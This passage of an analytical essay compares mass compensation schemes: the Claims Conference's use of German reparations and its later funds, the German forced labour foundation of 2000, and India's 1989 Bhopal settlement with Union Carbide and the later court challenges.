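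These distinctions had little to do with what a person had suffered, and requiring individual proof did not prevent them. A survivor living in Budapest could not claim compensation even with perfect evidence of four years in Auschwitz.

### How the Conference spent the 450 million marks

When the first money arrived, survivors wrote to the Conference asking for their share. Saul Kagan, its director, recalled letters from people who had divided the total by the number of survivors and asked for a cheque for 1,400 dollars. An equal share would have been much smaller. Jewish Virtual Library lists 750,000 Jewish victims in European countries outside the Soviet Union. The whole 107 million dollars, divided equally among them, would have come to about 143 dollars each, with nothing for survivors who had moved overseas.

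Protocol No. 2 required the Conference to go by need, so it made no such division. It passed most of the money to existing agencies, which gave people cash assistance, medical care, vocational training and housing grants. The main agency was a relief organisation, the American Jewish Joint Distribution Committee (the Joint), which received about 7.5 million dollars a year. Of the early allocations, 76 per cent went to relief, rehabilitation and resettlement, 20 per cent to culture and education, and about 4 per cent to administration, including part of the cost of the Israeli mission that bought the German goods.

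The Conference spent $84.6 million on relief and reconstruction, $19.45 million on culture and education, and $4.5 million on commemorating and documenting the genocide, according to totals that JTA reported in 1965. The $130 million in JTA's headline seems to include another $21.6 million that the Joint added from its own funds.

A good part of the money went into buildings. The Conference supported 480 capital projects in 29 countries, including 150 schools, 107 community and youth centres, 65 religious institutions and 56 homes for the aged. France, which had two-thirds of western Europe's remaining Jews, received the most. Kagan argued for building because the Nazis had destroyed these communities' institutions as well as their members' lives, and relief alone would not restore the institutions. No individual claim under the federal laws could have paid for a school whose pupils and teachers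 were dead, so a lump sum was the better way to compensate for such losses, and perhaps the only way.

The largest single programme was secret because the Conference could not openly spend the German money behind the Iron Curtain. From 1954 it sent cash and goods to Jews in central and eastern Europe under the deliberately vague name "relief in transit". By 1964 this programme had helped some 200,000 people. It cost about 48 million dollars, nearly half of the Conference's original funds. That was some 240 dollars per person over a decade.

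The compensation laws excluded these survivors, who were among the poorest, so the programme fits the test of urgent need better than almost anything else the Conference did. But nobody outside a small circle could judge whether the money reached the right people. The accounts that JTA summarised in 1965 list no such programme. The programme would probably have been impossible with a fixed list of beneficiaries or a payer that had to approve every grant.

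Spending on culture was harder to justify under a test of need. About 13,000 people a year attended schools, seminaries and adult courses that the Conference financed. About 1,800 victims held fellowships as scholars, artists or writers, including the novelist André Schwarz-Bart, whose *The Last of the Just* won the Prix Goncourt in 1959. The Conference also helped found Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial and archive.

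The conflict came into the open in 1964, when about 15 million dollars remained and the Conference expected to close. The Joint wanted to spend it on relief, but Nahum Goldmann, still the Conference's president, wanted it for culture and argued that "what maintained a people is cultural life, and not hospitals". The Conference gave a third to relief and two-thirds, 10.4 million dollars, to a new Memorial Foundation for Jewish Culture.

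Goldmann thought of the payment as compensation to the Jewish people as a whole, but the Joint had the stronger case under the test of need in Protocol No. 2, because many survivors were still poor or ill in 1964. Yet no survivor could have blocked the decision, and West Germany had little leverage left, since it paid its last instalment that year.

### Who made the decisions

Organisations held the seats in the Conference, and the 23 founding members ranged from the ultra-Orthodox Agudath Israel to the American Jewish Committee. Kagan remembered that some of their leaders had spent their public lives opposing one another. This breadth gave the Conference its authority with the West German government and made it unlikely that a single religious or political faction would take control of the money.

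Survivors as such had no say in the Claims Conference until their own organisations joined in the late 1980s, more than 35 years after the agreement. Henry wrote in 2002 that Jews of central and eastern Europe had no specific representation among the members, though the board had added one "pan-European representative" in 2000. The leadership barely changed, with Goldmann as president until he died in 1982 and Kagan as director until 1998.

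The Joint's position was also awkward, because it was both a leading member of the Conference and the largest applicant for its money. This sometimes caused friction. The Joint was probably the only organization that could have run relief on that scale across Europe, so excluding it would have hurt the people the fund was meant to help. But its competitors had to apply for grants to a body that included the Joint.

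### Heirless property in East Germany

These questions became more pressing in the 1990s, when the Conference gained its own large source of money. East Germany had never compensated Nazi victims. After reunification in 1990, the German government made the Conference the legal successor to unclaimed Jewish property in the former East Germany, and the Conference sold much of it. From 1995 to 2000 it distributed more than 400 million dollars from the proceeds. Israeli institutions received 213.8 million and projects in the former Soviet Union received 122 million, much of it through welfare centres for survivors who had never received anything from Germany.

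Some of this property did have heirs. Owners' families had only until December 1992 to file, after which unclaimed property could pass to the Conference. Heirs who learned of their rights too late ended up in dispute with an organisation that existed to help Nazi victims. The Conference set up a Goodwill Fund to share the proceeds with them, and had to raise their share in the late 1990s after complaints. The fund had paid out 136 million marks by 2000. JTA reported that the board later created another fund of about 61 million dollars for heirs who had missed the earlier deadlines.

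Without the deadline, the Conference could not have sold the buildings and helped elderly survivors while they were alive. The dispute shows how easily unclaimed property can be mistaken for heirless property. This problem did not arise with the 450 million marks in 1952, because that money did not come from the sale of identifiable houses.

Survivors also objected to how the money was used. The Conference set aside 20 per cent for research, education and documentation of the Holocaust, and Yad Vashem received the largest share of that. Many survivors thought all of it should go to survivors who now needed care. Other critics accepted the purpose but thought famous museums could raise money elsewhere, while newer programmes had to compete for small grants.

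The Conference could reply that the property had belonged to the dead, and that the living were not the only people with an interest in how it was used. But the survivors' case is persuasive on timing, because a sick woman of 85 needs help now, while education can wait for other donors. The Conference seems to have moved some way towards the survivors' position. At the later meeting, the board approved 136 million dollars a year from the property, of which slightly less than 18 million, or 13 per cent, was for education.

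### New funds from 1980

Compensation for individuals was extended after the "final" law of 1965. From that year, more Jews were able to leave the Soviet Union, and many would have qualified if the deadlines had not passed. West Germany refused to reopen the law for them, but in 1980 it agreed with the Conference on a separate Hardship Fund. Further funds followed, each for people whom the earlier arrangements had not covered.

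| Start | Fund | Whom it was for | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Hardship Fund | Jewish victims who reached the West too late to claim under the laws | 5,000 marks, once |
| 1992 | Article 2 Fund | Victims in the West who had received little or nothing | 500 marks a month |
| 1998 | Central and Eastern European Fund | Jewish victims still living in the region | 250 marks a month |
| 2015 | Child Survivor Fund | People who had survived as children | About 2,750 dollars, once |

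By the end of 2000, more than 238,000 people had received the Hardship Fund payment and more than 53,000 were drawing Article 2 pensions. These flat-rate payments were much simpler than compensation under the old laws. Applicants to the first three funds had to show that they were victims and in hardship, but officials did not try to measure each person's damage. In this respect, individual compensation had moved closer to the rule in Protocol No. 2, which gave need priority over loss.

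The simpler programmes paid recipients less than the older laws had. A pension of 500 marks was half the earlier average and did not rise with the cost of living. Henry also notes that the new programmes did not carry the same legal rights. An applicant under the 1956 law could challenge a refusal in court and sometimes change the law for everyone. Victims whom the later funds did not cover depended on the next round of negotiations.

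The outcome of later negotiations could depend on publicity. By 1995 Germany was unwilling to make new compensation commitments, and survivors in eastern Europe still had no pension. Then the press reported that Germany was paying disability pensions to Latvian veterans of the Waffen-SS. In May 1997 the American Jewish Committee published an advertisement with photographs of a former Nazi officer and a Holocaust survivor, and asked readers to guess which one received a German pension. In August it published an open letter from 82 American senators. Germany agreed to a fund for survivors in eastern Europe, and payments began in 1998, 53 years after the war.

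Reopening was possible partly because the 1952 release was narrow, so Germany could not reject a new request by citing the agreement it had already signed. Companies and governments that pay compensation today usually want a more final settlement. But for victims, the freedom to ask again was a poor substitute for a right to be paid, because Germany could refuse for as long as it could bear the criticism, and people died while they waited.

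### The fraud disclosed in 2010

The Hardship Fund also made the Conference's own staff responsible for deciding whether individuals qualified. Until 1980 the Conference had negotiated for payments that German agencies then made, and had given grants to institutions.

In November 2010 federal prosecutors in New York charged 17 people with defrauding the Hardship and Article 2 funds. Employees of the Conference had approved false applications for people who did not qualify, in exchange for part of the money. The scheme had run for more than a decade, and the known loss eventually reached about $57 million. In 2013 a jury convicted the official who had directed both funds. The Conference had received an anonymous letter of warning in 2001, but its inquiry at the time did not uncover the scheme.

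The loss to fraud was small compared with what the funds paid out. The Article 2 pensions alone cost more than 300 million marks a year by 2000. The loss therefore did not justify a return to the medical examinations of the 1950s, which kept far more money from people who were entitled to it. Simple tests do make false claims easier, because an applicant may only need to invent a birthplace or wartime address. But the staff who were supposed to check those facts took part in the fraud, so stricter rules for applicants would have achieved little without independent checks on the staff.

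### Payments in 2025 and 2026

Germany and the Conference still negotiate every year or so. J-Wire's *70th anniversary of the Luxembourg Agreements* reports a speech in which the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, said payments had totaled more than 80 billion euros by the end of 2021. The annual sums have kept rising even as the number of survivors falls. According to The Forward's *German Holocaust reparations increase again this year, but plateau expected*, direct payments to survivors have been declining, while the cost of their care has grown.

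Newsday (2025) reported that Germany agreed in October 2025 to provide 923.9 million euros (1.076 billion dollars) for survivors' home care in 2026, the largest such budget in the Conference's history. The home care budget was 34 million euros in 2009. In the same negotiations, Germany agreed to extend a programme of one-time hardship grants, worth nearly 1,700 dollars each, through 2028, and to provide 204 million dollars for Holocaust education over four years. Germany now pays directly for Holocaust education, which survivors had not wanted funded from heirless property.

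A further agreement in 2026, between governments, funds remembrance and does not compensate anyone. i24NEWS's *Germany to boost annual Yad Vashem, Holocaust museum funding* (2026) reported in July that Germany would raise its yearly contribution to Yad Vashem to 5 million euros. The agreement replaces a 2020 arrangement that would have provided 1 million euros a year until 2031, according to The Jerusalem Post's *German FM Wadephul to sign agreement giving Yad Vashem five million euros*.

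The negotiators of 1952 did not provide for survivors' home care, and could not have calculated what it would cost. A survivor who was 20 when the war ended was 27 when Adenauer and Goldmann signed the agreement in Luxembourg, and turned 100 in 2025. eJewishPhilanthropy reports that the cost of this care is likely to keep rising for a few years, as the remaining survivors need more of it, and then fall sharply as they die.

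## The German forced labour fund of 2000

West Germany's compensation laws and the later hardship funds paid for imprisonment, damaged health and lost careers, but never for forced labour itself. *The German Compensation Program for Forced Labor* (Saathoff, Gerlant and colleagues, 2017), written by people who ran the later payments, reports that Nazi Germany put more than 20 million people to work in mines, factories, farms and households. In 2000 the German parliament set up the foundation Remembrance, Responsibility and Future (EVZ, after its German initials) to pay surviving forced labourers. The foundation received a lump sum of about 10 billion marks (5.1 billion euros), half from the state and half from German companies.

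### The lawsuits that brought industry to negotiate

For decades, German courts had rejected most claims by former forced labourers. Judges ruled that the claims came too late, or that the labourers could not sue for wages without a contract. Some employers no longer existed. Others argued that the regime had made them use forced labour, and the courts often agreed. Norbert Wollheim, who sued the chemicals manufacturer I. G. Farben, was one of the few to win.

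In 1998 survivors began bringing class actions in the United States, under an old law that then let foreigners sue there over violations of international law. The outcome was uncertain, but the companies had to pay their lawyers either way, and the press was reporting that they used sophisticated legal arguments to deny responsibility for atrocities in which they had plainly taken part. Large newspaper advertisements called for boycotts. A note in the German Law Journal, *Foundation Law for the Compensation of Forced Laborers Held to be Constitutional* (2000), describes the foundation as industry's "speedy resolution to high-risk American trials". The Social Democrats and Greens, who came to power in Germany in 1998, had also agreed to create a foundation.

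The talks lasted until July 2000. They involved the German and American governments, the companies, Israel, five states in central and eastern Europe, the Claims Conference and the survivors' American lawyers. The survivors' side wanted to calculate the total from the number of victims and how severely they had suffered. The German side started from what it thought it could raise, and the companies would consider only a single fixed payment. But the prospect of protection from further lawsuits led the Germans to increase their offer.

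Historians had estimated that about 2.25 million survivors might qualify, including 280,000 who had worked in concentration camps or ghettos. The parties later set maximum payments of 15,000 marks for that group and 5,000 for everyone else. Paying all 2.25 million the maximum would have cost about 14 billion marks, but the foundation's law reserved 8.1 billion for forced labour (EVZ Foundation, 2000). Most of the rest went to claims for lost property and insurance and to a permanent endowment. Under the law, the donors have no duty to pay more, so any shortfall would fall on the survivors.

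### Contributions from a whole industry

Seventeen companies started the collection. Money came in slowly, so they sought help from the industry associations, and the appeal went out to some 200,000 firms. Newspapers published lists of companies that had used forced labourers and had not yet paid. About 6,500 firms eventually contributed, according to the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive. The 17 founders provided about 60 per cent of industry's share, and four per cent of the contributors provided 94 per cent of it. Companies could deduct their payments from taxable income, so taxpayers bore part of industry's half in addition to the state's half.

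Industry's negotiators wanted contributions from firms that had committed no Nazi crimes, including some, such as software companies, that had not existed at the time. They argued that they could approach such firms only if part of the money went to "future-oriented activities", and at first they wanted half the total for this. Survivors' representatives suspected that industry was trying to clear its record. The two sides settled on 700 million marks, seven per cent of the total, for an endowment that still finances education, human rights work and help for survivors. Some uninvolved firms do seem to have contributed, since Reuters' *Germany ends war chapter with "slave fund" closure* (2007) describes many, but not all, of the contributing companies as having profited from forced labour.

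Pooling the money removed the need to connect each victim with a particular company, a problem the lawsuits could not solve. A survivor whose employer had gone out of business, or who had never known the employer's name, could receive as much as someone who had worked for a famous manufacturer. But no firm had a legal duty to contribute, and the law did not tie contributions to the number of people a firm had exploited. A firm that had used thousands of forced labourers could pay little or nothing if it was willing to accept the bad publicity.

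### Seven partner organisations and three categories

The law contained most of the allocation plan. It divided the 8.1 billion marks among seven partner organisations, each responsible for the survivors who had lived in its area on 16 February 1999. Five were national bodies in central and eastern Europe. The Claims Conference handled Jewish survivors elsewhere, and the International Organization for Migration (IOM), an intergovernmental body, handled non-Jewish survivors elsewhere. The figures below come from Saathoff and colleagues, except those in the last column, which are the final fund divided by the number of recipients. Each organisation also had to cover its running costs from its fund.

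| Partner organisation | Initial fund (million euros) | Final fund (million euros) | Recipients | Euros per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 926 | 1,011 | 483,287 | 2,090 |
| Ukraine | 881 | 883 | 471,167 | 1,870 |
| Russia | 427 | 444 | 252,543 | 1,760 |
| Claims Conference | 1,059 | 1,197 | 158,097 | 7,570 |
| Belarus | 355 | 355 | 129,485 | 2,740 |
| IOM | 276 | 431 | 88,784 | 4,850 |
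| Czech Republic | 216 | 217 | 75,769 | 2,860 |

The averages differ largely because the groups had different histories. People who had done forced labour in a concentration camp, a ghetto or a comparable place could receive up to 15,000 marks (7,669 euros), and most of the Claims Conference's recipients were evidently in this category. People whom the Nazis had deported to work in harsh conditions in industry or for public authorities could receive up to 5,000 marks (2,556 euros).

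The companies had wanted to leave out farm labourers, arguing that they had suffered less. Polish organisations won a third category, which allowed each partner organisation to pay other victims up to 5,000 marks if its funds allowed. Nearly half of all recipients were paid under this category, and they received about 22 per cent of the money. In Poland a deported farm worker got 1,125 euros, half as much as a deported factory worker.

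### Relaxed evidence and two instalments

Applicants had to submit any documents they had, and the partner organisation also had to look for evidence. If neither found anything, the organisation could still accept a claim that was credible in some other way.

IOM relied on this rule more than the national bodies did, because it had never dealt with Nazi victims and had no files on them. It expected at most 100,000 claims and received more than 332,000. Its staff grouped claims by details such as place of confinement and employer, so that one person's papers could support another's account. They compiled a "Book of Evidence" showing more than 200 kinds of document and how strong each was as proof. The foundation also paid for a network of over 350 archives that searched for names. When no record turned up, IOM accepted an account that matched those of a group it already recognised. Sinti and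 Roma from south-eastern Europe depended on this most, since their claims were the hardest to verify. Even so, nsdoku's *EVZ*, a page by a documentation centre in Munich, says that tens of thousands of former forced labourers lacked the evidence they needed.

The organisations had a fixed amount to divide among an unknown number of people. Many applicants would have died if the organisations had decided every claim before paying anyone, so the law provided for two instalments. Camp survivors would get half of the maximum at once and other recipients 35 per cent, and the remainder would follow when the organisation had processed all its claims and knew what it could afford. An organisation that was sure of its numbers could pay more at the start, and the Polish one paid 75 per cent. Recipients disliked the system, and people in their eighties understandably did not want to wait for the second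 instalment.

More people qualified than the negotiators had expected. DW's *Race Against Time To Compensate Nazi-Era Slave Laborers* reported that the foundation covered the shortfall with 300 million euros in interest and cut the payments to heirs. Heirs were eligible only if the forced labourer had died after 15 February 1999, which excluded the families of the far larger number who had died earlier.

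The foundation's smaller programme for lost property paid nobody until a commission had decided all of the almost 35,000 claims. The commission sorted losses into nearly 70 types, such as farms, small businesses and bank accounts, and gave most types a standard value in points worth 145 euros each. After deciding the claims, it reduced the awards to fit the available money, by about 13 per cent for losses through persecution and 32 per cent for other losses.

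### Who was paid and who was refused

The foundation paid 4.4 billion euros to 1.66 million people between 2001 and 2007, according to the EVZ Foundation's *Facts & Figures* (2026). Many other applicants received nothing. Saathoff and colleagues report that the Polish organisation alone rejected 104,973 claims. Its appeals commission decided more than 70 per cent of appeals in the applicant's favour, often after helping to find missing evidence. Many of the first refusals were therefore probably due to poor records rather than false claims.

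IOM paid fewer than three in ten of its applicants. Over 100,000 of its claims came from Italian soldiers whom Germany had captured after Italy's ceasefire with the Allies in 1943. The Nazis had denied these men the status of prisoners of war and made them work as civilians. The law of 2000 gave prisoners of war no claim. After IOM had registered the applications, the German finance ministry decided that the Italians had been prisoners of war. Polish prisoners whom Germany had turned into civilian workers did qualify.

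Saathoff and colleagues give only the legal reason for this decision. But the total was fixed, so paying the Italians would have left much less for other survivors. At 2,556 euros each, 100,000 Italians would have received about 256 million euros, nearly all of IOM's original fund.

### What the companies got in return

Every applicant had to sign a waiver before knowing whether they would receive anything, or how much. The waiver took effect when the money arrived. It released German companies from all claims connected with Nazi injustice, and the German state from claims over forced labour and property. There were exceptions, such as the return of stolen art. But someone who accepted 2,556 euros for factory work also gave up claims against companies over unrelated wrongs. Saathoff and colleagues conclude that a waiver should not extend beyond the programme it belongs to. The Claims Conference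 did not sign away any individual's rights in 1952.

The law also barred further claims in German courts, including claims by people the programme had refused. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this in 2007, finding that the scheme struck a fair balance between individual property rights and the public interest.

Lawsuits were harder to block in American courts. The US government promised to file a "statement of interest" in any such lawsuit, telling the judge that the foundation should be the only remedy and that dismissal would serve American foreign policy. The statement was only advice and gave the judge no new legal ground for dismissing a case. A binding rule would have required a change in federal law or a treaty, and the Senate was unlikely to provide the votes.

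The companies would not hand over their money until the courts had dismissed all the pending lawsuits, and one judge would not dismiss the cases before her until the foundation was fully funded. Leading companies then publicly guaranteed industry's whole share, but the judge still refused, and an appeals court had to end the deadlock. The last suits ended in May 2001, and payments began in June instead of January. Meanwhile, the Polish organisation had started sending advances to some 60,000 of its oldest applicants on its own authority.

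### Speed against accuracy

Within each category, the programme of 2000 paid the same flat rate for a few months of forced labour as for several years, whereas the compensation laws of the 1950s had paid camp survivors for each day of imprisonment. The programme's designers expected that applicants could seldom prove when they had worked. The categories also reflected the severity of the work only roughly, because they depended on where people had worked and how they had got there, not on what had happened to them.

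Defenders point to the age of the survivors. The foundation's head, Michael Jansen, said in a report by Expatica (2003) that up to 15 per cent of those due to receive money had died or become incapacitated before it reached them. Measuring each person's suffering would have raised that figure, and the measurements would probably have been unreliable. The defence seems right on this point, but it is less convincing about the programme as a whole, because the worst delay was the 55 years before it existed, and the companies' demand for legal protection added another five months. Otto Graf Lambsdorff, who had negotiated for the German government, said in World Jewish Congress' *German forced labor compensation fund fulfills mandate* (2007) that "everything has run its course without a problem", though the Italians who were rejected would probably have disagreed.

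The fixed national shares are harder to defend. They let each organisation work at its own pace, which helped those that already had records. But they were based on estimates of how many survivors lived where, and probably also on how well each delegation had bargained. Only an organisation with money to spare could open the third category to more people. The Claims Conference did not use that category, so that it could pay more to those who had worked in camps. As a result, two people with the same history could receive different amounts, or one of them nothing, because they lived in different countries. The foundation used its interest to even out the funds for the two main categories. If it had also held a common reserve for the third, it could have reduced these differences without examining anyone's case more closely.

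Critics also thought the payments were too small, DW reported in June 2026. According to the EVZ Foundation's *Ten facts*, recognition of their suffering was at least as important to many recipients as the money. But IOM sent the cheques with a notice of the decision, instructions for cashing them, and no apology from Germany. Saathoff and colleagues call this a missed opportunity.

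## The Bhopal settlement of 1989

In 1989, the Indian government settled with Union Carbide before anyone had reliably counted the injured. Almost three times as many claims eventually succeeded as India's Supreme Court had assumed. The negotiators of the German forced labour fund, by contrast, had historians' estimates of how many survivors might qualify.

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, the capital of Madhya Pradesh, leaked 42 tonnes of the highly toxic chemical methyl isocyanate, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Additional Compensation for Bhopal Gas Tragedy Victims*. The gas blew into the huts beside the plant, killing thousands of people and injuring far more. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, and the American company Union Carbide Corporation owned 50.9 per cent of its shares.

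### The government as sole representative

Victims soon sued in the United States, where the courts had claims from about 186,000 people. India's *The Bhopal Gas Leak Disaster (Processing of Claims) Act, 1985* gave the central government the exclusive right to represent all claimants. The government could sue, drop a suit or settle on their behalf, and nobody could opt out. It only had to give "due regard" to the points victims asked it to raise, though they could have their own lawyer take part at their own expense. The Act also let the government claim its own costs of dealing with the disaster.

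According to InforMEA, a database of environmental law, the Act was passed because the victims' circumstances kept them from pursuing their claims fully. Most were poor, and few could have sued a multinational company alone. But the Act also bound victims who could have found a lawyer and would have preferred to sue.

In 1986 a New York judge, John Keenan, granted Union Carbide's request to dismiss the American suits because the witnesses and evidence were in India. The company agreed to accept the authority of the Indian courts. The Indian government then sued in Bhopal for about 3.3 billion dollars. By that time more than 500,000 people had sought compensation.

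### How the court chose 470 million dollars

The suit never went to trial. In December 1987 the district judge ordered Union Carbide to pay 3.5 billion rupees in interim compensation, and a higher court reduced this to 2.5 billion. Both sides appealed. The appeals concerned only the interim payment, but the Supreme Court urged the parties to settle the whole dispute.

In *Union Carbide Corporation v Union of India* (1989), the Supreme Court of India later explained how it arrived at the total. Union Carbide said it could not go above its earlier offer of 350 million dollars, which interest had raised to 426 million. The Attorney General would not accept less than 500 million, which meant the government had already given up about 85 per cent of its claim. Both sides left the choice to the court, which picked 470 million, slightly above the midpoint. The judges expected interest to bring this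 close to 500 million dollars, or 7.5 billion rupees, by the time the money reached the victims.

The judges also compared the sum with an estimate of the harm. In its court papers, the government mentioned 2,660 deaths and 30,000 to 40,000 serious injuries. The judges assumed 3,000 deaths and 52,000 serious injuries, for which they allotted about 5 billion rupees. They set aside 250 million for specialised medical treatment and 2.25 billion for some 150,000 lesser claims, such as those for minor injuries and lost livestock. They suspected that many claims already filed were unfounded or exaggerated, and expected that anyone seriously hurt would have gone to hospital.

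These allotments add up to exactly 7.5 billion rupees. The court published them in May 1989, almost three months after approving the settlement, and they look more like a check on a bargained figure than the method the judges used to reach it. The estimate could at best cover people who were already ill, but the settlement also ended the claims of those who would fall ill later.

The judges' main reason for settling was urgency. After more than four years of litigation, thousands of people were destitute, and the judges feared that "tomorrow might be too late for many of them".

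### What Union Carbide received

In *Union Carbide Corporation v Union of India* (1989), the Supreme Court of India ordered Union Carbide to pay 425 million dollars, including 5 million it had already paid, and its Indian subsidiary to pay the rupee equivalent of 45 million dollars. Both paid on time. No court had found them liable, and under the order the money was not a fine or punitive damages.

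In return, the settlement extinguished "all past, present and future claims" by Indian citizens, companies and public bodies, including claims over future deaths and illnesses. It covered both companies, their affiliates, and their directors, employees and lawyers. The court also ended the criminal cases. India and Madhya Pradesh promised to defend any later suit against the companies, so the government that had represented the victims would have to oppose any who sued.

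In Bhopal, the government released the claims of everyone affected, including children not yet born, whereas forced labourers in the German case signed their own waivers.

### More claimants than the court had assumed

The claims office, headed by a judge, had to decide who had suffered what. After a new public notice in December 1996, it received about 400,000 more claims. The Ministry of Chemicals and Fertilizers (2011) reports 1,029,517 registered claims, of which 574,376 led to an award.

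Union Carbide would have paid the same 470 million dollars however many claims succeeded. Before interest, that comes to about 2,290 dollars for each of the roughly 205,000 claims the court had assumed, but about 820 dollars for each of the 574,376 claims that succeeded. If every registered claim had succeeded, it would have been about 460 dollars each.

The table compares the court's assumptions with the final numbers, which come mostly from the government's later petition to increase the settlement. Each average payment is the total published by the Ministry of Chemicals and Fertilizers divided by the number of cases, then doubled because claimants later received a second, equal payment. The averages exclude 10,047 people who claimed for a death but received an award for an injury.

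| Category | Cases assumed in 1989 | Award planned in 1989 (rupees) | Cases recognised | Average payment (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 3,000 | 100,000–300,000 | 5,295 | 206,000 |
| Injury of utmost severity | 2,000 | up to 400,000 | 42 | 195,000 |
| Permanent disability | 30,000 | 50,000–200,000 | 4,902 | 97,000 |
| Temporary disability | 20,000 | 25,000–100,000 | 35,455 | 78,000 |
| Minor injury | 50,000 | 10,000–20,000 | 527,894 | 50,000 |

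The court's largest error was in minor injuries, where it assumed less than a tenth of the final number. If the claims office had kept to the 2.25 billion rupees meant for all lesser claims, each person with a minor injury would have received about 4,300 rupees, less than half the smallest award the judges had planned.

The actual payments were higher, mainly because most of the money had arrived in dollars and the rupee fell sharply. With interest included, the fund eventually paid out more than 30 billion rupees, about four times what the court had expected to distribute. Part of that gain only offset inflation. Prices rose almost fivefold between 1989 and 2010, judging by the government's later adjustment of its claim for consumer prices. If the dollar had fallen against the rupee, the victims would have received less, and they had no right to ask Union Carbide for the difference.

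The fund also lasted because the claims office found so few severe injuries. The judges had expected 32,000 people with permanent disabilities or injuries of the utmost severity, and the office recognised fewer than 5,000. Either the judges had greatly overestimated these injuries or, as victims' groups believed, the office had classed many seriously ill people as having minor ones. By 1991 officials had examined and classified nearly 360,000 people and found only 40 cases of total permanent disability, which the groups called shocking. The Supreme Court thought the officials had done the tests carefully, and it found no proof that they had played down the injuries.

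### Proving a claim, and waiting for payment

Under the settlement, victims did not have to prove anything against Union Carbide, but they still had to prove their cases to the claims office. They had to attend medical examinations, and officials expected them to have some record of treatment from soon after the leak. The groups complained that almost a third of claims had lapsed because people had not responded to a summons. Officials replied that they had sent three notices and publicised the examinations on the radio and by beating drums in the neighbourhoods.

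It was especially hard to prove that the gas had caused a death. *Basic Facts & Figures, Numbers of Dead and Injured, Bhopal Disaster*, by the campaign group Bhopal Medical Appeal, reports that families filed some 15,000 death claims and the government accepted just over 5,000. This fits the ministry's figures, since the 10,047 death claims it reclassified as injuries would account for nearly all the rest. The first payment on these claims averaged about 34,000 rupees, a third of the average for a recognised death. The office evidently accepted that the gas had injured these victims but not that it had killed them. Some families had died together, leaving no heirs to file a claim.

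The process was also slow, although speed had been the main argument for settling. The Department of Chemicals and Petrochemicals' *Bhopal Gas Leak Disaster* dates the first awards to November 1992, almost eight years after the leak and more than three and a half years after Union Carbide had paid. Legal challenges caused part of the delay. By 2004 the office had decided nearly all the claims and still had about 15 billion rupees. That July the Supreme Court ordered it to share the surplus among people who had already received awards, so many victims waited almost twenty years for half of their money.

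In 2003 the government told the Parliament of India that its rules provided for no interest on awards and no adjustment for the fall in the rupee. The surplus in effect made up for the lack of both.

### The challenges of 1989 to 1991

Victims' groups attacked both the Act and the settlement, objecting that the government had agreed to the terms without consulting the people it represented. In a separate case on the Act, the Supreme Court upheld the government's exclusive role but ruled that victims should have had notice of the proposed settlement and a chance to give their views. But the judges left the settlement in place because the need was urgent and victims could still be heard when the court reviewed it.

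The court decided that review on 3 October 1991. Writing for the majority in *Union Carbide Corporation v. Union of India*, Venkatachalliah (1991) took the complaint seriously and rejected the "paternalistic condescension" of telling victims that others had acted for their own good. Union Carbide's lawyer, Fali Nariman, argued that newspapers had reported the settlement widely, so victims who had not gone to court must have accepted it. Venkatachalliah noted that the groups before the court spoke for only a small share of the victims. But he still upheld the settlement, reasoning that the fund should be large enough for fair compensation, so the victims no longer had much of a grievance about not being heard. That reasoning is weak, because the victims would have wanted to be heard on the very question of whether the fund was large enough.

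Critics also argued that the Indian government was partly responsible for the disaster. If so, it had a reason to avoid a trial that might expose its failings, and it was a poor choice as the victims' only representative. The court never settled whether the government shared the blame. Venkatachalliah stressed that his orders did not treat the government as a wrongdoer, and another judge, A. M. Ahmadi, thought the question needed a separate case.

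The most common complaint was that 470 million dollars was too little. *Union Carbide's Bhopal Settlement Is a Disaster in Itself*, a February 1989 commentary in the Los Angeles Times, compared it with two American settlements. An asbestos company had agreed to pay 2.5 billion dollars for 60,000 claimants, or about 42,000 dollars each. The maker of the Dalkon Shield, a harmful contraceptive device, owed 2.9 billion dollars for 195,000 claimants, or about 15,000 dollars each. The commentary estimated that there were 500,000 claimants in Bhopal, which made the average there 940 dollars.

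The Supreme Court compared the sum with Indian road accident awards instead. By that standard, compensation for all the deaths would have come to less than 200 million rupees, and the court had allowed 700 million. Both comparisons are accurate, but they suggest very different fair sums. The Indian one means that a company pays less for killing poor people, since such awards depend on what the victims earned. The groups wanted damages in proportion to the company's wealth, as the court had recommended in an earlier case. Venkatachalliah replied that this principle might apply at a trial but could not invalidate a settlement.

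A trial would have been risky. The chief justice, Ranganath Misra, estimated that victims could not have expected money before about 2010. Union Carbide's Indian assets were worth only about a billion rupees, so the government would have had to collect most of any award in the United States. Courts there might have refused to enforce a judgment based on India's stricter rules of liability. The two sides also disagreed about how to prove the losses. Nariman argued that each victim would have to prove a personal injury at trial, which Venkatachalliah called "a struggle with infinity". The Attorney General wanted to prove the total from statistics and said the wrongdoer should bear any uncertainty. The judges left this question open. These risks were a good reason to settle, but they do not show that $470 million was the right sum.

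The court changed the settlement, reviving the criminal cases and telling the companies to pay for a hospital with at least 500 beds. It also ordered the government to use part of the fund to insure about 100,000 people for eight years, in case the gas later made them ill or caused birth defects in their children. If the fund ran out, the government had to cover the shortfall.

Ahmadi disagreed with that last order because he saw no basis for making Indian taxpayers pay a company's debt when no court had found the government at fault. If the money was too little, he wrote, the court should set the settlement aside and let the parties negotiate again or go to trial. But the judges had also held that Union Carbide could then reclaim its money with interest, so the victims would have had to pursue their lawsuit without a fund. The majority's order was better for them, though Union Carbide's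 payment stayed the same however many victims came forward.

### The refusal to reopen the settlement in 2023

In 2010 the Indian cabinet approved higher payments for deaths and serious injuries, but nothing more for minor injuries. It raised the payment for a death to a million rupees, less whatever the family had already received, according to the Ministry of Chemicals and Fertilizers. *Bhopal gas tragedy*, a report that year in the newspaper DNA, said that 42,000 of the 574,000 victims would benefit.

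That December the government also asked the Supreme Court to make Union Carbide pay more on top of the settlement, because more people had died or been injured than the court had assumed. It also claimed for its own spending on relief and for environmental damage. By 2022 the claim totalled between 122 and 140 billion rupees. Dow Chemical had bought Union Carbide in 2001 (Chemistry World, *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*), and the government named both companies in its petition.

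On 14 March 2023 the Supreme Court of India, in *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023), unanimously refused to add to the settlement. The judges found no legal basis for a "top up", because a settlement could only stand as agreed or be set aside for fraud, which the government had not alleged. They also gave weight to finality, and doubted that victims would gain from a case in which each of them had to give evidence.

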